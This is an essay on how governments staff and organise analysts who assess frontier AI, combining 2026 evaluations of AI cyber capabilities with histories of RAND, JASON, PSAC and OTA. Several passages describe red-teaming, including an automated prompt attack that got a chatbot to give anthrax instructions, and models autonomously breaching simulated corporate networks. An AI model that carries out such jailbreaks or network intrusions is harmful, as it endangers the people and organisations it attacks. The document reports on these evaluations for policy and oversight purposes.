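# Training and organising the specialist analysts who advise governments on frontier AI

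## What specialist AI analysts do for governments

Specialist AI analysts use technical or policy expertise in artificial intelligence to inform decisions that officials make. They test AI models, forecast what later models will do, assess threats, draft policy options and explain technical matters to ministers, legislators and regulators. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop these models. In November 2023 the United Kingdom founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside its science and technology department, to examine these models. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Other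 analysts work in legislators' offices, think tanks and universities.

### Deciding whether to worry about a new model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, because the company feared it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. A minister who reads such an announcement has to decide whether to warn hospitals, banks and power companies, and what to tell them. To decide, the minister needs to know whether the claim is true, how much more capable the model is than those already on sale, what kinds of network it can break into, and who will get to use it. The minister cannot settle these questions by rereading the announcement, because Anthropic both wrote it and held the model, and sceptics soon accused the company of exaggerating.

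Checking the claim required a model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise. In "capture the flag" tasks, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time; no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The other exercise, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

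AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. This matters to a minister as much as the numbers do, because it meant AISI could say that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but not whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

The results came out six days after Anthropic's announcement. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and to obtain a basic security certificate. Some researchers thought the early alarm was overdone, and The Record reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier was among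 those who cautioned against overstating the immediate threat. In June the research group Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). This supports the ministers' claim of a substantial advance in exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI thought the size of the advance in finding new flaws was unclear, because companies had sharply raised their spending on the search at the same time.

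The European Commission had no test results of its own for Mythos Preview, because AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received the model for safety testing. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that seven weeks after the announcement, Commission officials were preparing to visit San Francisco to ask for information and access. They had already held four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The Commission had not yet used its power under the EU's AI Act to designate certain models as systemic risks.

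### What developers know and governments do not

Model access is what a developer lets outside analysts see or test. It can mean a model before release, a model with its safeguards switched off, or only the product that any customer can buy. Even the fullest access shows analysts much less than the developer's staff know, including what data went into training, which versions exist, how each version behaved in internal tests and what customers ask of it. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities and monitoring usage for illicit requests. Ball distrusts central government regulators and would rather have private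 bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify the developers, but those bodies would initially lack the same information.

A model's name can mislead an outsider because different versions share it. AISI's first evaluation found that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial control systems. AISI then received a newer version, and Epoch AI notes that the April version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI had warned that the first failure proved little, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office part of the network, but an official who took that result as reassurance about power stations would have been wrong within weeks. Some of the public quarrel over whether Mythos Preview surpassed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also arose because people were comparing different versions. When the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, finally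 began testing Anthropic's later Mythos 5 in September, neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration the agency had, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Analysts can also lose access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies would keep new models from the institute, and Techzine cited an insider who said that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. AISI still had some access, however. By 1 December it had published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said that the institute had worked on a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's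 *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### The analyst's tasks

Those December tests show how the tasks of an analyst differ, and how a person can be good at one and poor at another.

Analysts test models in two ways. A red team, a group that simulates attacks, tries to break a model's safeguards. One AISI team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. A capability test measures what a model can do, leaving safeguards aside. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide what they could do. It tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2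 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time it was used, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. The prediction was wrong, but it named an event and a date, so anyone could check it. In April, Kendall and Jarvis had relayed a vaguer forecast, that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, as they once had. Doubling every four months gives an eightfold rise over a year, compared with a little under threefold at the earlier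 rate. The ministers did not say what was doubling, and a business leader could hardly plan without knowing.

In threat assessment, analysts connect a capability to the people who might use it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes security advice for British organisations, did this for Zero Energy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker would still have to get past the safeguards on public models, gain a foothold and outpace any defenders.

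Analysts must then turn the assessment into options that a government could adopt. This is difficult because acting early may entrench weak measures, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes agreeing on triggers in advance, so that a specified capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to tighter access controls or an independent review. Drafting these triggers requires a tester's understanding of what can be measured and an official's understanding of what a department can enforce.

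Specialist analysts explain technical results to ministers, and this may be the help that ministers most lack. According to headlines, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in five hours. That was the fastest run; the median took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off a Windows protection that worked poorly in the simulation, and no human team was watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. An official might dismiss the whole result because of these conditions, or overlook them and panic. A competent analyst would explain that the router error undermines any claim about breaking in from outside, but not the claim about what the models can do once inside. The analyst would add that AISI regards its figures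 as a lower bound on what the models can do, since they could do better with a larger budget or human guidance.

### Five institutional forms

Governments have organised this work in five main ways. An in-house institute, such as AISI, is part of a government and employs its own experts. In a placed-fellow scheme, such as the Horizon Fellowship in Washington, an outside body pays an expert to work for a fixed term in an agency, a committee, a legislator's office or a think tank. A contract research organisation, such as RAND, is outside government, and agencies pay it to study particular questions. A part-time panel consists of scientists who keep their university posts and meet to work on problems for officials. The usual example is JASON, which has advised the American defence establishment since the Cold War. An international assessment panel, such as the expert group behind the *International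 AI Safety Report*, summarises the state of knowledge for many governments.

An advisory cadre, a group of analysts selected and trained in a common way, can span several of these bodies. The bodies differ most in what their members can see and how close they are to decisions. An in-house institute can negotiate access to unreleased models, while a placed fellow may work near the person drafting a bill but have no model to test.

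### From recruitment to a changed decision

In each of these forms, an analyst makes a difference only if six things go right. Someone has to recruit a capable person, teach them what they lack, and place them where their knowledge is useful. The analyst then has to give sound advice, an official has to understand it as the analyst meant it, and a decision has to change. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all six would succeed about one time in four.

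Recruitment can fail because governments pay too little. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who accept lower pay have other strong reasons for joining, which can include a shared conviction about the dangers of AI. A body full of like-minded recruits is open to capture, in which advice is bent towards the interests or beliefs of a funder, an industry, a ministry or a professional community. Teaching fails when engineers never learn what a minister has the power to do, or when the syllabus becomes outdated. In December the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, and a course written in 2025 has presumably aged as fast. Placement can fail when analysts have legal backing but no model to examine, as was the case for European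 Commission officials in May 2026.

Advice can be wrong, as AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was. It can also change as it is passed on. The letter from the ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, described Mythos as "substantially" more capable at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models. A week later, the communications regulator Ofcom told operators of essential services that AISI had found it "incrementally" more capable. Both descriptions rest on the same evaluation, though Ofcom preserved the practical message by going on to describe a clear escalation. Finally, an official may understand the advice perfectly and still decide against it for reasons of cost, law or diplomacy. Those reasons are properly the official's to weigh, so an unchanged decision is weak evidence that the analyst failed.

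The chain helps locate faults, but real offices seldom work in such an orderly way. *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) criticises the model of a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. It draws on Carol Weiss, who studied how the United States government used social research. Weiss observed in a 1977 article that officials use research more to orient themselves to a problem than to reach solutions. Her *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) sets out seven senses in which policymakers can be said to use research.

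Researchers commonly distinguish three ways that governments use advice. Instrumental use means that advice changes a specific decision. Conceptual use means that it changes how officials understand an issue, whether or not a decision follows. Symbolic use means that officials cite it to justify a decision they have already made.

A single piece of advice can serve in more than one of these ways. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham quoted that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, including the words "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he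 announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, a plan to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda, and a review of every department's cyber defences. His talk of a "tipping point" looks like conceptual use. The cyber defence review is harder to credit to AISI, because an attack had knocked the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before. Burnham had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date.

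The ministers' April letter is also hard to classify. It followed AISI's test within days, which suggests instrumental use. But Kendall and Jarvis wrote that they wanted businesses to take the same steps the government recommended against traditional threats, so the test may have changed the timing and urgency of the warning but little of its content. Settling this would require knowing what the ministers had planned to send before they received AISI's results.

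## Choosing an institutional form: what earlier advisory bodies show

Anyone who sets up a body of AI analysts has to decide who its client is, who funds it, who chooses its questions and who may read its answers. Four American bodies made these choices differently during the Cold War, and their records are long enough to show the consequences. They were RAND, JASON, the President's Science Advisory Committee, which was a part-time panel that served the White House, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA employed its own experts, as an in-house institute does, but it worked for Congress and had no laboratory. Politicians closed two of the four, and JASON nearly closed in 2019, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work.

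### RAND and the air-base study

Just after the Second World War the Army Air Forces paid the Douglas Aircraft Company to run a research project called RAND, so that civilian scientists would go on working on air power. Douglas also sold aircraft to the Army Air Forces, so it had a conflict of interest in advising them on which aircraft to buy. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, with help from the Ford Foundation, and the new United States Air Force remained its main client.

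The Air Force paid RAND for a broad programme of research instead of buying one study at a time. In a history of the relationship, RAND (1996) says its founders believed it would produce invaluable results if it had access to the Air Force at all levels and the greatest possible freedom to set its own research goals. RAND's staff could visit factories, depots and flight lines because the Air Force owned the bombers and could let them in. A government that hires AI analysts today can't give them the same access, because private companies hold the models.

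RAND became famous for systems analysis, a method that compares complete ways of reaching a goal, taking into account their costs and the opponent's likely response. A systems analyst asks which mixture of bombers, tankers and bases would destroy the required targets for the least money despite the enemy's best efforts to prevent it, whereas an engineer might ask how to make a bomber fly further. The classic example is the air-base study led by Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training.

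In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND about bases for the bombers that would strike the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter widened the question from where to put the bases to how the whole bombing force should operate. A base's location determines its distance from the targets, from the best points of entry into enemy defences, from its source of supply, and from the places where an enemy could launch an attack on it. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) worked out how these four distances together affected the cost of extending the bombers' range, the placement of enemy defences, losses to enemy fighters, supply costs and losses on the ground.

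Basing aircraft near the Soviet Union shortened each flight, so they could fly more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered an overseas force that could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based in the United States. They added that the value of the extra strikes depended on how the campaign unfolded over time. A quick turnaround was worth little if the first strike decided the war.

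A base near the Soviet Union is also easier for Soviet bombers to reach, and losses from an attack can cancel the advantage of being closer. Suppose 100 bombers overseas can fly 250 strikes in the time 100 bombers at home fly 100. If a surprise attack destroys 60 of the overseas bombers before they take off, the remaining 40 can fly 100 strikes, the same number as the force at home. With heavier losses, the home force does better, provided it escapes attack itself.

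Wohlstetter's team compared four systems. The bombers could operate from forward bases overseas, from overseas bases further back, from the United States with refuelling in the air, or from the United States with brief refuelling stops overseas. Bombers stationed overseas were too easy to destroy on the ground, while refuelling the whole force in the air required a very expensive fleet of tankers. The team recommended basing the bombers in the United States, with brief refuelling stops overseas.

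General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had asked for the work to go faster. When the analysts finished this phase in 1953, they tried to persuade the Air Force by giving briefings throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. The Air Force came to use its overseas bases largely for refuelling, but it was also buying tankers and longer-range bombers for its own reasons, so RAND's work doesn't explain the whole change.

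The results did not stay valid for long. In the same year that the full base study appeared, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning. RAND could revise its conclusions so quickly partly because the people who had built the analysis still worked there and still had a contract.

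### Systems analysis in the Pentagon

Robert McNamara brought the method into government when he became defense secretary in 1961. He made the RAND economist Charles Hitch his comptroller, and Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, later ran the Office of Systems Analysis. They compared weapons by mission rather than by service, so the Air Force's missiles had to compete with the Navy's submarines for the same money. Hitch's budget system set out each mission's costs over several years, and in 1965 President Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt it too.

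The analysts' position had changed more than their method. Generals could ignore the reports they wrote at RAND, but now they advised a man who could overrule the generals. Many officers resented young civilians who put calculations ahead of military experience.

A deeper objection applies to analysts of any age, civilian or military. Somebody has to choose the goal, the measure of success and the boundary of the problem, and correct calculations can't make up for a bad choice. RAND learned this in 1950, when Edwin Paxson ranked bombers largely by the damage they could do per dollar and ended up favouring a cheap turboprop. The Air Force wanted fast jets and rejected the study. Wohlstetter later wrote an article on nuclear deterrence that a general criticised for undervaluing overseas bases. In his reply, *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he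 said he considered the bases indispensable but had dealt at length with only one of their functions, support for the nuclear deterrent. He had mentioned their other military, political and economic roles but left them aside. That is a fair answer, but an official with a budget to cut may well remember the article's conclusion without its limits.

Civilian agencies found the method harder still, because few of them had a goal as clear as destroying a list of targets. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1969 that they could not make the budget system work, and the Nixon administration stopped requiring it in 1971. AI policy resembles the civilian case more than the bomber case. An analyst can compare the cost of two ways to secure a data centre, but there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and ministers ought to know who chose the measure they are given.

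### Scientists in the White House

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. (The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives the date as 1956, apparently in error.) It replaced a committee founded in 1951 that had sat outside the White House. Most members were scientists who kept their university posts, and the president's science adviser chaired their meetings. The White House paid for the committee and gave it many of its questions, though members could raise their own. They published some reports, including one on pesticides in 1963, but gave much of their advice in private.

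This arrangement worked while presidents wanted the advice. It broke down when Richard Nixon pressed ahead with projects that many of the scientists thought foolish. The tenured professors among them did not depend on the White House for their income and saw no reason to keep quiet.

One of those projects was a supersonic airliner. In 1969 a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin, a committee member, advised the administration to stop funding its development. Nixon continued the project, and the White House withheld the panel's report. Garwin testified against the aircraft before Congress in 1970. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and the administration released the report that August, after a lawsuit.

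Missile defence caused a similar quarrel. Garwin and Hans Bethe, who each served on the committee at some point, published a technical critique in *Scientific American* in 1968, during the Johnson administration. When Nixon proposed his own system in 1969, George Kistiakowsky, who had chaired the committee under Eisenhower, was one of the scientists who argued against it in the Senate. The system survived the Senate vote by the narrowest of margins.

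In early 1973 Nixon abolished the committee and the post of science adviser, and gave the adviser's duties to the head of the National Science Foundation. He was also reducing the White House staff, so the dissent may not have been the only reason. Still, he had little incentive to keep a panel whose members were helping his opponents in Congress.

People still disagree about whether Garwin behaved well. The next president will confide less in advisers who have campaigned against a president's decision, but if advisers stay silent while the White House hides a report, Congress votes on a project without knowing that the government's own experts advised against it. Much of the difficulty came from not having a clear rule. An advisory body can agree with its client in advance which discussions stay private, when reports come out, and whether members may comment on a decision using public information.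 AI advisers will need such a rule sooner than most, since many of them already speak and publish on the questions they advise on.

The committee also had no legal protection. It depended on the goodwill of one client, and when it lost that goodwill, nobody else could keep it open. Congress established a White House science office by law in 1976.

### JASON and the contract crisis of 2019

According to Gizmodo (2019), JASON was founded in 1960 and has roughly 50 members. The group at first worked mostly on physics problems for the military and later took up artificial intelligence, health care and climate change. Its members are academics with security clearances who do most of their JASON work in the summer. Government sponsors propose questions, and the group decides which of them it can usefully take on. Members hear briefings in the spring, spend about six weeks together in California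 in June and July, and write their reports, many of which are classified.

JASON's members choose their own successors, which makes it hard for a sponsor to fill the group with people who agree with it. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked JASON to admit three people the agency had picked. The members refused, DARPA withdrew its sponsorship, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. But scientists tend to choose people like themselves, and for decades JASON's members were mainly physicists. An AI panel that chose its own members could end up recruiting from a single school of thought about AI risk, and no outsider would be able to correct this.

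JASON's members controlled who joined but not the group's funding. In 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office ran JASON's contract through MITRE, a non-profit. Lobner (2019) explains that any agency could commission a study by adding an order to this main contract. This was convenient and gave JASON many clients, but all their studies depended on it. On 28 March the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a replacement contract, and the existing one expired on 31 March.

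The cancellation became public on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing, as Aftergood (2019) reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. Cooper questioned the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. She knew that the Pentagon had done something and had asked her staff to find out more. International Business Times (2019) reported that the Pentagon said it no longer needed the group's advice, while JASON's leader said that other agencies still wanted it. The vice chair, Ellen Williams, saw a "very real chance" that the group would in effect disband after its spring meeting. Defense News reported that the department had not ruled out using the group again.

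The NNSA saved JASON because it was waiting for three studies. *A golden reprieve for JASON* (Gaulkin, 2019) lists their subjects as the cyber security of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium. The agency's contract ran only to the end of January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA* (Leone, 2019) describes a letter of 3 May in which 28 members of Congress asked the Pentagon for an explanation, but the NNSA had already acted by then. JASON continued after the NNSA contract ended, and in 2024 it reported to the National Science Foundation on research security.

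JASON came closer to closing than its reputation would suggest. It survived more because a second client had unfinished work with it than because its work had been admired for sixty years. A panel on frontier AI would be safer with separate contracts from, for example, a science ministry, a security agency and a regulator, even though this would mean more paperwork.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

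Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. In the debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Legislators considering a new programme often had to rely on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money. Parliamentary committees face a similar problem when they question an AI company about its own model.

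A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. A committee chair could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. An ordinary member of Congress could not request one. The statute required executive agencies to give OTA information on request but barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities.

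A full OTA assessment took a long time. Staff defined the question, gathered information, convened outside experts and representatives of interested groups, hired contractors to work on parts of the problem, and sent drafts out for review. The finished report set out policy options with their advantages and drawbacks, but recommended none of them. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said this suited Congress because many members don't want to be told what to do and prefer a trustworthy account of their choices. OTA gave its reports to committees and published nearly all of them.

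The office was small. Its appropriation grew from $2 million in the 1974 financial year to $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and contractors supplied much of the specialist knowledge. In total, it produced about 750 assessments, background papers, memoranda and other documents.

OTA's slowness was the most common complaint, from supporters as well as critics. Reports could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had made its decision. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that late reports might have intellectual value but "did not help Congress". OTA tried to make up for this with briefings, testimony and shorter papers.

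Late advice can still be useful. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), recalls that after the 2001 anthrax letters to politicians and journalists, lawmakers turned to a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction, even though OTA had closed six years earlier. The report was useful because it explained the subject well and was publicly available. Few evaluations of an AI model would still be useful after eight years, but an explanation of how to regulate access to models might be.

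### Why neutrality did not save it

The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave the best-known explanation of OTA's neutrality in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He saw it as a strategy for survival more than a virtue of the staff. An expert who works for a president gains by sharing the president's aims, but OTA answered to both parties, both chambers and dozens of committees, any of which might punish it for taking sides. Its managers therefore learned to keep policy preferences out of their reports. If Bimber is right, a government that wants neutral advice has to make its advisers answerable to political rivals, because hiring neutral people isn't enough.

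The strategy had real success. The New Republic cites a 1990 survey of congressional staff in which nobody called OTA "not useful" and half called it "very" useful. It also cites a 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute, usually placed on the right, and the Brookings Institution, usually placed on the centre-left, which concluded that members of both parties considered the agency highly credible.

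The sharpest disagreement was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the conservative Heritage Foundation praised OTA's independence and quality controls but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the plan. OTA's director had asked three analysts to review OTA's paper on the plan, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later sat in Congress as a Democrat, thought OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

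An even-handed process can show that the analysts didn't start with the answer, but it can't resolve this sort of dispute. When a party's leading policy rests on a technical claim, an honest finding that the claim is false is unwelcome to that party and helps its opponents. Analysts who report on whether AI safeguards work should expect the same accusation.

The members of Congress who closed OTA rarely argued that it was biased. Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and one of Congress's own offices was an easy first cut. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House appropriations subcommittee responsible, called OTA's service "invaluable" and its staff "good, solid professionals", but said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the auditors at what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do the same work. Representative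 Amo Houghton, a fellow Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would substantially harm CRS, and no transfer became law. OTA closed in 1995, with a small budget the following year to wind up its affairs.

The rule about who could request work from OTA probably hurt it. Committee chairs benefited most from OTA, and the Democrats who held those posts lost them in January 1995. The new chairs had little experience of commissioning its work, and ordinary members had never been able to. Because OTA was neutral, it had few enemies but also few supporters who would give up something else in the budget to keep it.

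### What replaced it, and the attempts at revival

Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so it could still reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a board. Instead it has built a substitute inside GAO. GAO ran a pilot in 2002, on the use of biometrics at borders, and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140.

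*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title, including studies of how developers train generative models and of AI for cybersecurity. GAO also publishes two-page summaries, which partly address the old complaint about speed.

But an auditor gets into disputes unrelated to technology. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget law, and its funding has become a partisan issue. In 2025 House appropriators proposed a cut that FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* puts at 40% and the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* puts at 49%. The Center, which campaigns for OTA's return, reported that GAO officials were particularly worried about technology assessment. The cut did not go through,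 but almost 200 employees left. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed another cut, of 25%, while a Senate draft in November offered $860 million, an increase of nearly 6%, according to Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December. Even $860 million would pay for about 10% fewer staff than GAO had at the end of the 2024 financial year.

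The latest bill to revive OTA, H.R. 10946, dates from 29 October 2026. Four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, sponsored it. It would rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology, and several of its provisions respond to the old criticisms. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get a reply within 14 days. The board would still approve major assessments, but it would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practicable and publish yearly figures on those requests. The office could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

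The bill's weak point is funding. It specifies no amount, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* gives the most recent request as $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget adjusted for inflation. At GAO's average staff cost, about $233,000 a person by Brown's figures, that would pay for about 26 people and no contractors. They would have to answer questions from any of 535 legislators within two weeks and also write long assessments, which the quick questions would probably crowd out.

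The bill had not passed by the start of December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. The next Congress may be more receptive, since the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democratic majorities have not been enough to revive OTA before. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final law left the money out, and a revival bill failed in 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers.

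Other proposals would leave OTA closed. In July, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal commission, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), that would permanently establish GAO's technology team in law. The commission was still looking for sponsors at the time. Its companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a congressional science adviser with a renewable five-year term, much as the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, favours keeping GAO's team and reviving OTA beside it, with different specialisms. The overlap would give critics the same argument that Packard used in 1995, but if one body lost a budget fight, the other could still advise Congress.

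### Matching the form to the need

| | RAND | President's Science Advisory Committee | JASON | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Independent since 1948 | 1957–1973 | Since 1960 | 1972–1995 |
| **Client** | Air Force at first, many agencies later | The president | Pentagon, NNSA and other agencies | Committees of Congress |
| **Who paid** | Mainly the Air Force in its early decades | The White House | Sponsoring agencies, through one main contract | Congress |
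| **Who chose the questions** | Client and RAND's staff together | The White House and members | Sponsors proposed, members accepted or declined | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it |
| **Members** | Full-time staff | Part-time scientists | Part-time academics | Full-time staff and contractors |
| **Reports** | Some public, many classified | Some public, much private advice | Some public, many classified | Nearly all public |
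| **What ended or saved it** | Long contracts, then more clients | Nixon abolished it after members dissented in public | NNSA stepped in when the Pentagon left | Congress cut its funding despite praise from both parties |

Four cases from one country can't prove that any institutional form causes success, and none of these bodies had to study a product that private companies controlled and changed every few months. The cases are better evidence about how advisory bodies lose support than about how to test an AI model.

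A small standing panel with direct access to the decision-maker, like the President's Science Advisory Committee, is the fastest of the four. Its members already know the subject and can meet at short notice, though they still need someone to run the tests. Neither a summer study nor an 18-month assessment could have been as fast as AISI's work on Mythos Preview.

When the work must be secret, JASON's form suits a narrow technical question that a few cleared scientists can answer in a summer, such as whether a method for protecting a model's weights would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service. RAND's form is better for secret work that will take years. In both cases, the client needs a rule for eventually publishing the advice, or outsiders cannot check it.

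The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had the best form for earning public trust, because rival parties shared control of it, it published its reasoning, and it left decisions to elected officials. A new version should let ordinary legislators request help, so that more of them would miss it if it closed.

An advisory body that is meant to learn over the long term needs a form like early RAND's, with full-time staff, a contract that lasts for years, and freedom to correct earlier studies without waiting for a request. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, also learns over decades, but by summarising other people's work. If a government wants analysts to notice when last year's AI policy no longer makes sense, it will have to keep paying them even when ministers have no questions for them.

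## Building a technical institute inside government

Britain's AISI was able to test Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic's announcement because it already had researchers, computers and a working relationship with the company. A government that wants the same ability has to hire people whom AI companies also want, pay them on civil service terms, and then ask those companies for access to their models. Britain's experience shows which of these problems money can solve, because its agency is the best funded in the world for this work, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

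### The UK institute's people and money

AISI began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalls the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him that progress had surprised even them. He set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI that November.

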